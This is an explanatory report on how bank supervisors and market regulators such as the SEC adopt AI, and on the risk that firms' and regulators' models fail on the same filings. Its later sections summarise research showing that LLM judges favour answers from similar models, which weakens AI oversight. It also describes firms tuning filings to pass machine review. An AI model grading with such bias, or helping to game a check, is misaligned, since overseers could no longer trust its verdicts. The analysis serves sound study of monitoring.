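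Central Banking reports that the share of institutions using AI rose from 24.2% in its 2025 benchmark to "more than 75%" in 2026. The 2026 figure is slightly wrong. Nine of the 35 institutions (25.7%) said they didn't use AI, which leaves 26 users, or 74.3%. Central Banking may have subtracted the previous year's figure from 100, which gives 75.8%. The error hardly affects the trend. The small sample is a more serious limitation, because each institution accounts for almost three percentage points and the rise could look quite different if another group of authorities had replied.

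The increase is still believable. The 2025 figure is close to the 29% in Prenio's survey from early that year, so the starting point is probably about right. An authority can also become an AI user very quickly, by buying its staff an AI office assistant. Central Banking found that summarising was the most common use and that larger teams used AI the most. Both findings suggest that much of the growth has been in general office tools rather than in systems that assess filings.

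The most useful figures for the argument about filings are the Cambridge survey's results for particular tasks. Of the 108 regulators that answered about supervision and inspection, 24% were piloting AI or had deployed it, but only five had deployed it fully. Of the 89 that answered about monitoring banks' solvency and liquidity, five had deployed it fully. These categories include much besides reading documents, so the number of authorities with a fully deployed machine reader could be lower. The first premise is therefore true of some authorities and some filings, and is becoming true of more, but it was false as a general description of how supervisors worked at the start of 2026.

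In the same survey, 40% of firms reported advanced adoption, twice the share of regulators. Montagner (2026) says in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* that more than 85% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI in some form. The ECB observed in February 2026 that use had also spread within banks, from specialist modelling teams to everyday operations.

The headline gap of 20 percentage points exaggerates the difference between supervisors and the firms that send them most of their filings. Most of the firms in the sample were fintechs, and 47% of these were advanced users, compared with 30% of traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Regulators were about ten points behind the traditional institutions. The wording of the question probably also added to the gap. The survey describes the highest stage of adoption as transforming an organisation's strategy and competitive advantage.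 Only 2% of regulators chose it, compared with 14% of firms, which is unsurprising because public authorities have no competitors.

Firms are nonetheless ahead of regulators in both richer and poorer countries. In advanced economies, 51% of all firms and 33% of regulators were advanced users. In emerging and developing economies, the figures were 32% and 10%. The 33% for regulators in advanced economies is close to the 30% for traditional institutions, but that 30% includes institutions in poorer countries, where adoption is lower. The regulators furthest behind are mostly those with the smallest budgets. Prenio found no such divide between richer and poorer countries, perhaps because the authorities in the suptech network were enthusiastic about the technology whichever country they came from.

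The gap is wider for AI agents. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 28% of regulators were at least piloting agents, compared with 52% of firms. If banks start using agents to prepare filings, many of their supervisors will have little experience of how agents fail.

Many supervisors also know little about the AI that firms use. Only 24% of the regulators in the survey collected data on how widely firms had adopted it, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Just 18% collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers. Without this information, an authority can't tell whether its own tool runs on the same model as the banks' drafting software, so it can't judge the risk of shared failures. The UK authorities do collect adoption data, by surveying firms every two years.

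### The case that supervisors use too little AI

Danielsson, whose warnings about shared AI engines are a main source of the argument, also worries about nearly the opposite problem, that supervisors will adopt AI too slowly to keep up with banks. On this view, competition forces banks to adopt AI, because a bank that falls behind its rivals will have higher costs and lose customers. Supervisors face no comparable pressure, since banks can't switch to a more efficient supervisor. The gap should therefore grow by itself, leaving supervisors to oversee firms whose methods they don't understand.

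The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance explains its survey results in much the same way. It says that competition pushes firms to get commercial value from AI quickly, whereas regulators face procurement constraints and have less tolerance for risk. Blame probably matters too. A supervisor whose AI tool wrongly accuses a bank will have to explain why it used the tool, but one that misses a fault because nobody had time to read a long document is much less likely to be asked why it had no AI tool to help.

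Supervisors also could never match the spending of large banks. The ECB charged banks €690 million in supervisory fees for 2025, equal to 0.19% of the administrative expenses and depreciation of the large banks it supervises directly, and 0.16% for all the banks in the system. Large banks therefore spend over 500 times as much on running themselves as they pay for ECB supervision, although these fees don't cover everything that national authorities spend.

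Much of the outside pressure on supervisors over AI is to let firms use more of it. Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, wrote to the UK finance minister about the Bank's work on AI. They described three roundtables, held in late 2025, on what was holding firms back from adopting AI and how the Bank could support them. These are sensible questions, but answering them would speed up firms' use of AI rather than the supervisor's.

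A simple example shows how supervisors that fall behind could miss faults they would otherwise find. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 long filings, 10 of which contain a serious fault, and has time to read 20 closely. Close reading exposes a fault 80% of the time. If staff choose the 20 at random, they will find 1.6 faults on average. Now suppose a machine reads all 100 first and flags 70% of the faulty filings and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones. That makes 25 flagged filings, 7 of them faulty. If staff read 20 of the 25, they will find about 4.5 faults on average, nearly three times as many as before, even though the machine misses three of the ten faulty filings.

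Even a much worse machine would help. If it flagged only 30% of the faulty filings, staff would find 2.3 faults. Real supervisors choose better than at random because they already know which banks worry them, so the true gain would be smaller. But critics of machine review often compare it with a careful person who reads everything, and most supervisors have no such person.

Machine ranking does harm in this example if the machine flags faulty filings less often than sound ones. If it flagged only 10% of the faulty filings, staff would find about 0.9 faults, fewer than if they had picked filings at random. This is plausible because the machine may flag a bank that admits its subsidiary would be hard to sell and miss one that leaves the problem out. Supervisors who want the benefits of ranking therefore need to test how the machine treats candid filings, as well as how many faults it finds.

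Adoption figures also don't show that authorities with more AI supervise better. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. If regulators can't tell whether their tools help, the 20% with advanced adoption may only have spent more money. Waiting also has some advantages, because a supervisor can learn from banks' mistakes and meanwhile keep relying on staff who ask difficult questions.

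The strongest objection to supervisors catching up with banks on AI is that both may come to rely on similar models. The quickest way to catch up is to build on a commercial foundation model, as banks do. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators and 63% of firms had internal workflows built on outside models, and Montagner notes that banks often get their generative AI from a handful of large suppliers. A supervisor that hurries to catch up may therefore review filings with a model closely related to the one that wrote them. This would reduce the risk of using too little AI but make it more likely that the supervisor's and the bank's systems fail in the same way.

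This objection is strong against language models that read a bank's prose but much weaker against other kinds of AI, which supervisors who want to catch up can choose first. The ECB's OSICredit, which Hoppe also describes, starts with data on individual loans, which may cover millions of mortgages at one bank. It uses machine learning to pick out the credit files that deserve attention, and inspectors then review them one by one. Another ECB system flags unusual values in banks' stress-test submissions and lets supervisors compare the banks' projections with those from the supervisors' own models. Neither system depends on how persuasively a bank writes. A bank could still submit false data, but it would have to falsify many records consistently, and an inspector might ask to see the paperwork behind any of them.

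Building such systems takes longer than buying an office assistant. They need clean data, staff who understand both banking and software, and computer systems that can run them. Prenio's respondents most often named outdated technology, data security and a lack of skills as obstacles. World Bank staff, writing in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report about authorities in developing countries, found the more sophisticated uses of generative AI mainly at authorities that had been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. An authority that starts now and wants quick results will find it much easier to buy the same language models as the banks.

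## Machine review at the SEC and other market regulators

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, brokers and investment advisers, began analysing filings by machine soon after the 2008 financial crisis, more than a decade before companies could ask a language model to write them. Discussions of "AI at the SEC" can easily confuse two of its jobs, reviewing what firms write about themselves and monitoring how people trade. The argument about firms and regulators both using machines applies much more to reviewing filings than to monitoring trades.

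### Five times better than random

*The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017), by the SEC's then acting chief economist, describes the agency's early work. Staff began by counting words, searching company filings for mentions of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to see whether the filings could have given early warning of the financial crisis. Three banks mentioned the contracts in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. Even an earlier increase would have helped only someone who already knew to search for these contracts.

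The SEC then turned to topic modelling, which finds themes in a set of documents from the words that tend to occur together, and measures how much of each document concerns each theme. Nobody has to choose the themes in advance. SEC researchers found that companies facing enforcement actions over their financial reporting wrote less than usual about their performance, which Bauguess thought was consistent with playing down bad news. Topic modelling can therefore sometimes detect what a filing leaves out. This signal is probably weaker now, because a language model asked to discuss a company's performance will write a section of normal length even if the company wants to reveal little.

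The SEC's tool for investment advisers, firms that manage other people's money or advise on it, worked in two stages. The first looked for unusual filings by measuring their topics and tone (how often certain negative financial terms appeared). The second combined those measurements with the results of past examinations, or inspections, to predict which advisers posed particular risks. Staff used the predictions to help decide whom to examine next.

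Bauguess reported that in back-tests, which run a tool on old data, the algorithms were "five times better than random" at identifying language in advisers' filings that could merit a referral to enforcement. An experienced examiner would also do better than picking filings at random. The figure measures how well the tool found such language, not how much more fraud the SEC caught.

It doesn't give the miss rate either. The natural reading is that suspicious language was five times as common in the flagged filings as in all filings. If so,

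share of suspicious filings caught = 5 × share of all filings flagged.

If 200 of 10,000 filings (2%) contain such language and the tool is five times better than random, 10% of the filings it flags will contain the language and the other 90% will be false alarms. If it flags 500 filings, it catches 50 of the 200 and misses 75%. If it flags 1,500 at the same accuracy, it catches 150 and misses 25%. Bauguess didn't say how many filings the tool flagged, so the same figure could describe a rather good tool or one that misses most of these filings. He acknowledged the false alarms and said that expert staff knew to examine the results critically.

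Like a test of Heimdall against past assessments, the back-test leaves out whatever the human reviewers missed. The SEC's tool was trained on those same examinations, so it may overlook the same kinds of cheating. Bauguess himself said of fraud, "You don't see it until it's found." His figure is decent evidence that software could cheaply reproduce some of the examiners' judgment, which is valuable to an agency that can't examine every adviser every year.

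### The task force, and which tools are in use

By late 2024, SEC staff routinely used machine learning in their work on company filings. FedScoop's *Inside the SEC's AI approach*, based on an interview with Dave Bottom, then the agency's chief AI officer, describes staff using it to analyse risks and trends and to assess disclosures more efficiently. Generative AI was at an earlier stage, with Bottom running a handful of pilots, some of them to summarise documents for the SEC's lawyers. The US government's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 28 uses of AI across the whole SEC, so the total doesn't show how many involved reading filings.

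In August 2025, the SEC set up an AI task force under Valerie Szczepanik, who had previously run its financial technology hub, according to the SEC's press release (2025). The task force coordinates AI projects across the agency, removes obstacles to them, and looks for the uses with the greatest benefit. It deals with the SEC's own use of AI and doesn't write rules for companies' use. PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI?* links its creation partly to the number of filings the SEC receives, about 4,700 a day.

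The task force has since changed its name. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 requiring federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". A week later the SEC updated its web page, *Super Intelligence at the SEC* (2024), which now refers to the "SI Task Force". The new name is no evidence that the task force's tools have become more capable.

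*OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) is the most informative document on which AI tools SEC staff can use. In September 2025, staff already had access to several language models through secure internal systems and were evaluating other commercial products. The plan doesn't specify how staff used the models. An agency-wide framework for managing AI risks was still in draft.

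The plan also notes that outside vendors own many of the SEC's AI products, so the agency may not have access to their code or weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. This makes Bauguess's kind of back-test harder to repeat. A language model trained on the public internet has probably learned from news reports about past frauds. If the SEC gives it an old filing from a company that later collapsed in scandal, the model may get the right answer only because it recognises the company. A fair test would need filings made after the model was trained, or examination results that the SEC never published.

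The SEC publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses, but its divisions can ask to withhold some of them. This is sensible because a detailed description of a machine reader would help firms tailor their writing to it. But outsiders may therefore never learn about the tools most relevant to this argument.

*AI-Ready Data at Scale*, an undated set of slides by Gerig, an SEC official, lists software that summarises comment letters, in which members of the public give their views on proposed rules. The SEC also uses the term "comment letter" for the questions its staff send to companies about their filings, but this software does not review companies. Gerig's diagram of the tool includes agents labelled researcher, report generator, supervisor and reviewer, so the SEC has at least designed a system in which AI checks AI. Gerig also writes that staff were building a layer of descriptions on top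 of the SEC's data sets so that AI tools could search them more easily.

In March 2026, Atkins (2026) gave a broader account in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, saying the task force's work included tools to assess which firms to examine, detect misconduct, review disclosures faster, respond to public input on proposed rules, and evaluate risks to the whole market. He didn't say which of these tools staff were already using. The table shows what the sources establish and what they leave open.

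| Use | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which investment advisers to examine | Bauguess, 2017 | In use by 2017 |
| Analysing company filings with machine learning | FedScoop, late 2024 | In use by 2024 |
| Language models for staff | Szczepanik, September 2025 | In use, for unspecified tasks |
| Summarising the public's letters on proposed rules | Gerig, undated | Listed as an SEC use |
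| Making SEC data easier for AI tools to search | Gerig, undated | Under construction |
| Reviewing disclosures faster with the task force's tools | Atkins, March 2026 | An aim; he didn't say whether it was in use |

None of the documents from 2024 onwards gives an error rate for any of these tools. The fivefold figure from 2017 applies to a system that predates today's language models, so it can't substitute for the missing error rates.

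Atkins also set limits. People must be involved at every stage of the SEC's risk assessment programme, and an algorithm's output can't be the sole basis of an enforcement action. Bauguess stated almost exactly the same principle nine years earlier, when the technology was very different.

The principle is good, but it mainly protects firms from false accusations. Atkins justified it as a demand of due process, which concerns how an authority treats someone it accuses. If the machine wrongly flags an adviser, a person has to look at the evidence before anything serious happens. The principle helps much less when the machine wrongly ranks an adviser at the bottom, because nobody has accused that adviser of anything.

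### What a machine can do with a company's filing

US law requires the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. When staff find something unclear, incomplete or inconsistent, they send the company a comment letter. The company replies, either defending its wording or agreeing to change it. The exchange may go through several rounds, and the SEC publishes both sides once the review is over.

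A machine can help with much of this. It can check that required items are present, compare this year's risk section with last year's, reconcile figures in the text with the accounts, and look for contradictions between the filing and the company's website. It can also suggest questions based on what staff asked similar companies. Current language models would probably do several of these tasks better than a tired lawyer reading a 200-page report.

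It is harder to tell whether a company left out something important. The legal test, which Atkins restated, is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important when deciding whether to invest. Suppose a company's second-largest customer has privately told the company that it will leave next year, but the filing states only that losing a major customer could harm results. A language model that knew about the departure could easily work out that shareholders would want to know. But nothing in the filing reveals the departure, so neither a better model nor a human reader could detect the omission.

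This is why the letters are more valuable than the reading alone. Staff can ask whether any major customer has given notice, and the company must answer truthfully or risk serious legal trouble. A machine could propose that question too, but it might propose the same sensible questions for every company, and companies would then develop standard answers. Useful questions are often unusual ones from a reviewer who knows the industry and has heard something.

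Atkins wants to rely more on broad principles than on lists of required items, because he thinks too much minor information can hide what matters. That may well be better for investors, but it makes machine review harder. Software can check with near certainty whether a company has filled in a required item, but it has much less basis for judging a filing when the company decides what is important enough to include. Bloomberg Government reports that the SEC under the Trump administration also considers many filings far too long. Shorter filings would be easier to read but would give software fewer details to check against one another.

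There is little sign so far that AI has transformed this part of the SEC. *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026) contains notes from a March 2026 conference where staff described their recent work. Between 13 November 2025 and 19 March 2026, they sent first comments on over 600 filings, compared with just over 300 in the same period a year earlier, with fewer people. The notes don't mention AI. Staff had paused regular reviews of listed companies to clear a backlog of more than 1,000 registration statements (the documents companies file before selling securities to the public) that had built up during a government shutdown. They expected to complete fewer regular reviews than in earlier years.

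Dunshee also reports that staff were still preparing comment letters for publication by hand and were about five months behind. Part of the work is removing bank account numbers, addresses and tax IDs. If machines already did most of the agency's disclosure review, it would probably have automated this work first.

SEC staff were already sending fewer comment letters before the shutdown. *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season*, by Breheny, Fox and colleagues, cites a survey in which both the number of letters and the number of companies receiving them fell in the year to June 2025. As at bank supervisors, filings would often get no close reading without machine review.

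Companies could use AI to predict what SEC staff will ask. *AI in the Financial System* (2026), by the US law firm KJK, reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise is piloting its own language-model platform, partly to help its investor-relations team anticipate questions from financial analysts. Predicting SEC comments is a similar task, and companies could practice on the past letters and company replies that the SEC publishes. The pilot shows that the method is feasible, but it doesn't show that companies use it to predict SEC comments.

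Predicting a reviewer's questions can be harmless or even helpful. A company that foresees a question about its customers may put the answer in the filing, so neither side has to write a letter about it. But the company is gaming the review if it uses the prediction to find wording that avoids the question.

### Trades and texts

Market surveillance uses a different kind of evidence, data that people generate by trading rather than text they write to persuade a regulator. In 2017, the SEC was already processing about two terabytes of options data a day, which Bauguess compared to 500 million double-sided printed pages.

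The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, does much of this surveillance. It looks for patterns such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to buy a share without intending to complete them. The apparent demand raises the price, and the trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. FINRA has used deep learning, a kind of machine learning that learns complicated patterns from examples, to find such manipulation in sequences of orders.

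The exchange has recorded every order, so a spoofer can evade such a system only by trading differently, for example by using smaller orders or spreading them across several accounts. That costs money and may make the manipulation less effective, whereas a company can change a sentence in its annual report at no cost and without changing its business.

FINRA also reviews some text, because brokers must submit certain advertisements to it. When one language model writes an advertisement and another checks it, the situation is much closer to the one in the argument. Whether the argument applies to FINRA therefore depends on which of its jobs we mean.

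In June 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was still exploring whether agentic AI could act as a "first responder" in market surveillance. Such an agent might take an alert about unusual trading, collect the surrounding orders and any relevant news, and recommend how urgently a person should investigate. This is less worrying than an agent that approves annual reports, because its main evidence would be trading records.

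A firm's writing could still influence the agent indirectly. UK firms must send the FCA reports on trades they find suspicious, and those reports include the firm's own explanation. An agent might close an alert because a broker had offered a plausible, well-written reason for the trades. The FCA could reduce this risk by having the agent assess the trading data before giving it any explanation.

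The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is harder to compare with the SEC because national authorities review most EU companies' reports, while ESMA coordinates them and directly supervises only a few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies. Listed companies in the EU must publish their annual financial reports in a format that software can read, with electronic tags on the main figures. The tags let software find a company's profit instantly and compare it with thousands of others. Contrary to a common assumption, they don't make the profit figure more reliable, because the company still calculated it, often using estimates such as how many customers will fail to pay.

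It matters more whether the firm chose what a record contains, and whether someone else holds a record that could contradict it, than whether the record consists of numbers or words. A firm has little choice over what the record of an exchange trade contains, and the exchange and the other party have their own records that could contradict it. A broker that reports its orders to a regulator could leave some out, but it would risk a mismatch with the exchange's data. The value of a building that a company hasn't sold depends much more on the company's judgment, and a paragraph on the company's outlook depends on it almost entirely.

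The rest of the argument still applies to surveillance. Brokers run their own software to detect abusive trading by their clients, and if that software and the regulator's were trained on the same past cases, both could miss a new kind of manipulation. The miss rate is also as hard to determine for trades as it is for filings. But the third premise, that a firm can tune its account until it passes, mostly doesn't apply to surveillance.

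Regulators seem likely to use language models mainly where that protection is missing. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* recommends that the SEC use traditional machine learning for quantitative data and generative AI for complex narrative material. The advice is sensible because language models are good at reading prose, but much of that prose comes from the firms under review. The article also points out that the SEC can't put confidential data into public AI tools and would have to run models in secure government clouds or its own data centres. That would keep the data secret, but the SEC and a company might still rely on the same model.

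## Correlated errors: when both machines fail on the same filings

A company and its regulator can use the same model without much harm if the regulator's tool still catches the mistakes the company's tool makes. The argument's second premise is that the regulator's tool often won't, because both tools fail on the same cases.

Two systems have correlated errors if they err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. This is separate from how often each system errs. If a drafting tool often gets a bank's legal structure wrong and a reading tool often misreads tables, both are poor, but the reading tool could still catch most of the drafting tool's mistakes. A shared vendor doesn't guarantee correlated errors, because two tools that run on one model may work from different data and so err on different filings. Tools from rival vendors may err on the same filings if both vendors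 trained their models on much the same text. Two systems that usually agree may simply both be right. If each is right in 90% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 81%.

### How much a modest correlation matters

Let *p* be the share of filings that contain a serious fault when the bank submits them. Let *q* be the share on which the supervisor's machine reader reaches the wrong verdict, either by passing a faulty filing or by flagging a sound one. The correlation *r* between the two errors is 0 if they are unrelated, and it rises as they coincide more often. A faulty filing gets through when both machines err on it, which has the probability

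*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The first part, *pq*, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second part is the excess overlap. It follows from the definition of correlation, which is the excess overlap divided by the product of the two errors' standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Among 10,000 filings, with *p* = 5% and *q* = 10%, 500 are faulty. If *r* = 0, the reader passes 50 of them. If *r* = 0.3, the probability of a joint error is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654, or about 0.0246, and the reader passes about 246.

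| *r* | Faulty filings passed (of 500) | Miss rate | Filings flagged | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10% | 1,400 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 115 | 23% | 1,269 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 49% | 1,008 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 377 | 75% | 746 | 90% |
| 0.69 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 90% |

The last row shows the highest correlation possible with these error rates. In that case, the reader passes every faulty filing and flags 500 sound ones, but it is still 90% accurate.

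Accuracy is the same in every row because the reader always makes 1,000 mistakes, so a test that only counts mistakes would not detect the change in their mix. With *r* = 0, the reader makes 950 false alarms and misses 50 faulty filings. With *r* = 0.3, it makes 754 false alarms and misses 246.

Testing the miss rate instead would help, but only if the test filings contain the kinds of faults that a bank's language model produces. A supervisor would most naturally test its reader on old filings in which staff had found faults, or on filings in which they had planted some. People made most of those faults. The reader might catch 90% of them and still miss half of the language model's faults, because the reader's errors are correlated with the model's and the test contains none of the model's errors.

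The reader's daily output could also mislead the supervisor. If the supervisor replaced an unrelated reader with one that raised *r* from 0 to 0.3, the number of flagged filings would fall from 1,400 to about 1,008. Staff would deal with fewer false alarms, banks would complain less, and the supervisor might conclude that filings had improved.

The formula is a simplification because it treats each filing as either faulty or sound. A long recovery plan may contain several faults, and the reader needs to catch only one for a supervisor to start asking questions.

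### The shared blind spot

In his slides, Danielsson describes what he calls the shared blind spot. If a bank's model misses a danger, that is normally the bank's own problem. The authorities are supposed to combine information from many banks to find dangers that no single bank can see. But if they use the banks' own model to do this, they will miss the same danger, however many banks they include. And when every institution reports the same assessment, people take the agreement as evidence that the assessment is right.

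Suppose ten banks all write in their recovery plans that they could sell a certain kind of bond within a month. A supervisor would reasonably trust ten separate judgments more than one, but if all ten banks got the estimate from the same model, the supervisor has little more than one judgment. In general, *n* opinions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%).

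Danielsson expects most authorities to end up with the same models as the firms, a state he calls a monoculture. Their main alternative to buying from the banks' vendors is to run a weaker open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers. He doubts this would make much difference, because developers train open-weight models on much the same data. Institutions also buy financial data from the same few suppliers, such as Bloomberg and S&P, so even unrelated models may start from the same wrong price. The one exception he names among authorities is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, but even that may not help much if the model learned from much of the same text.

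Many firms and regulators already use the same AI provider. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, OpenAI was the most popular provider of foundation models among both groups, used by 76% of firms and 48% of regulators. Another 24% of regulators used no foundation model, so OpenAI's share among those that did was about 63%. A firm and a regulator picked at random from the survey would have about a 36% chance of both using OpenAI.

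This is a lot of overlap, but the survey doesn't show which tools handle filings. A regulator may use OpenAI's models only to translate letters, and a bank may use them only to write code. OpenAI also sells several models, which don't all make the same mistakes. However, some institutions may share a model without knowing it, since software vendors build foundation models into their own products. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that users at the end of this supply chain may not know about weaknesses that someone further up has already identified.

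### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer considerably more often than chance would produce, even if they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, pairs that both answered wrongly chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

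Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages leave out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so they aren't values of *r*. They do matter for a reader that works out its own answer and compares it with the filing. If the bank's model overestimates the sale price of a subsidiary and the reader's estimate is too low, both are wrong, but the reader will flag the mismatch. It misses the bank's mistake only if it makes roughly the same one.

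Kim and colleagues also ran a task that is closer to judging a filing. Twenty models rated how well CVs suited job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. With an *r* that high in the filing example, 475 of the 500 faulty filings would pass. But 0.65 probably overstates the shared error. Whether a CV suits a job is partly a matter of opinion, and if the human rater was too harsh on a candidate, all 20 models would seem to err in the same direction.

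A forecasting result has the same weakness to a greater degree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so three excellent forecasters with nothing in common would also have highly correlated errors by this measure.

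Newer models still make many of the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They measured how different the models were by compressing pairs of their answers to unrelated prompts, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. They also scored each pair of models for shared wrong answers, with 0 meaning no more than chance. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar, which is still above chance. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers did not help identify pairs with fewer shared errors, as the score was about 0.14 for both the closest and the most distant pairs by that measure.

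### Lessons from independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

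In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The programs rarely failed, and six never did. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as the 126 or so that their statistics imply for independent failures. Four of the students, for example, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

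About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. Similarly, a bank's internal checks should catch many of the unusual mistakes in a draft filing, so the mistakes that reach the supervisor may be mostly the kind that everyone overlooks. In that case, *r* would be higher for submitted filings than for first drafts.

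Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students. It used 48 programs, written in three programming languages by five agent systems. More than one program failed in 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that runs through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

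Ron and colleagues did measure *r*, the correlation between programs' failures, for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems (the correlation is undefined if one program never fails). In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so *r* was 1. In another 50, it was zero or negative. The correlation was therefore usually either 1 or no higher than zero, depending on whether both programs contained the same mistake. If the same pattern holds for filings, an average *r* of 0.3 could mean that a reader easily catches most kinds of fault but almost never catches a few others.

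Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, almost the maximum of 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but had almost no effect on the mistake that programs had in common.

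*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a broader study by Nogueira and colleagues of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs captured less than half of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. In the filing example, the machine reader stops 254 faulty filings when *r* = 0.3, compared with 450 if failures were independent, so by a similar measure it captures 56% of the possible improvement.

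### Do models favour text like their own?

A regulator's model might make the same errors as a firm's model, and it might also be lenient towards text that resembles what it would have written. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this leniency extends to other models in the judge's family, and more generally to any model that makes similar mistakes. They had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, with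 51% correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

A judge may prefer its own work because that work is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier tests for failing to separate bias from quality. Goel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by controlling for each model's accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received. These figures aren't values of *r* either. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks, and that they relied on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity.

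If the same thing happens with filings, it will distort the ranking of banks as well as the verdicts on them. A bank that drafts its plan with a model related to the supervisor's would get better grades than a bank whose staff wrote an equally good plan themselves. The supervisor would then spend too much time on banks that write their own plans.

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of 130 models became more similar as the models became more accurate. Banks and supervisors will both want the most accurate models, which make fewer mistakes but are more likely to make the same ones. Suppose that *p* falls from 5% to 1% and *q* from 10% to 2%, while *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of faulty filings that the supervisor misses rises from 49% to 72%, but only 100 of the 10,000 filings are now faulty, so the number that pass falls from 246 to 72. The filings on record are more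 reliable overall, but the 72 faulty filings that remain could still be worse than the earlier 246 if their faults are the rare and serious ones that matter in a crisis.

### Shared flaws or just hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the evidence that models have too much in common. (Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.) They argue that models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students can both get the hard exam questions wrong without copying. When they added an estimate of each question's difficulty to the analysis of the Helm data, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

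They don't conclude that models are independent, because models in the Hugging Face data still formed groups that seemed to reflect who had built them and how. They also showed that the method can hide a monoculture. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, because the method treats any question that all of those models get wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared when they added models from other companies. A supervisor that tested only closely related models could therefore miss a weakness because all of them shared it.

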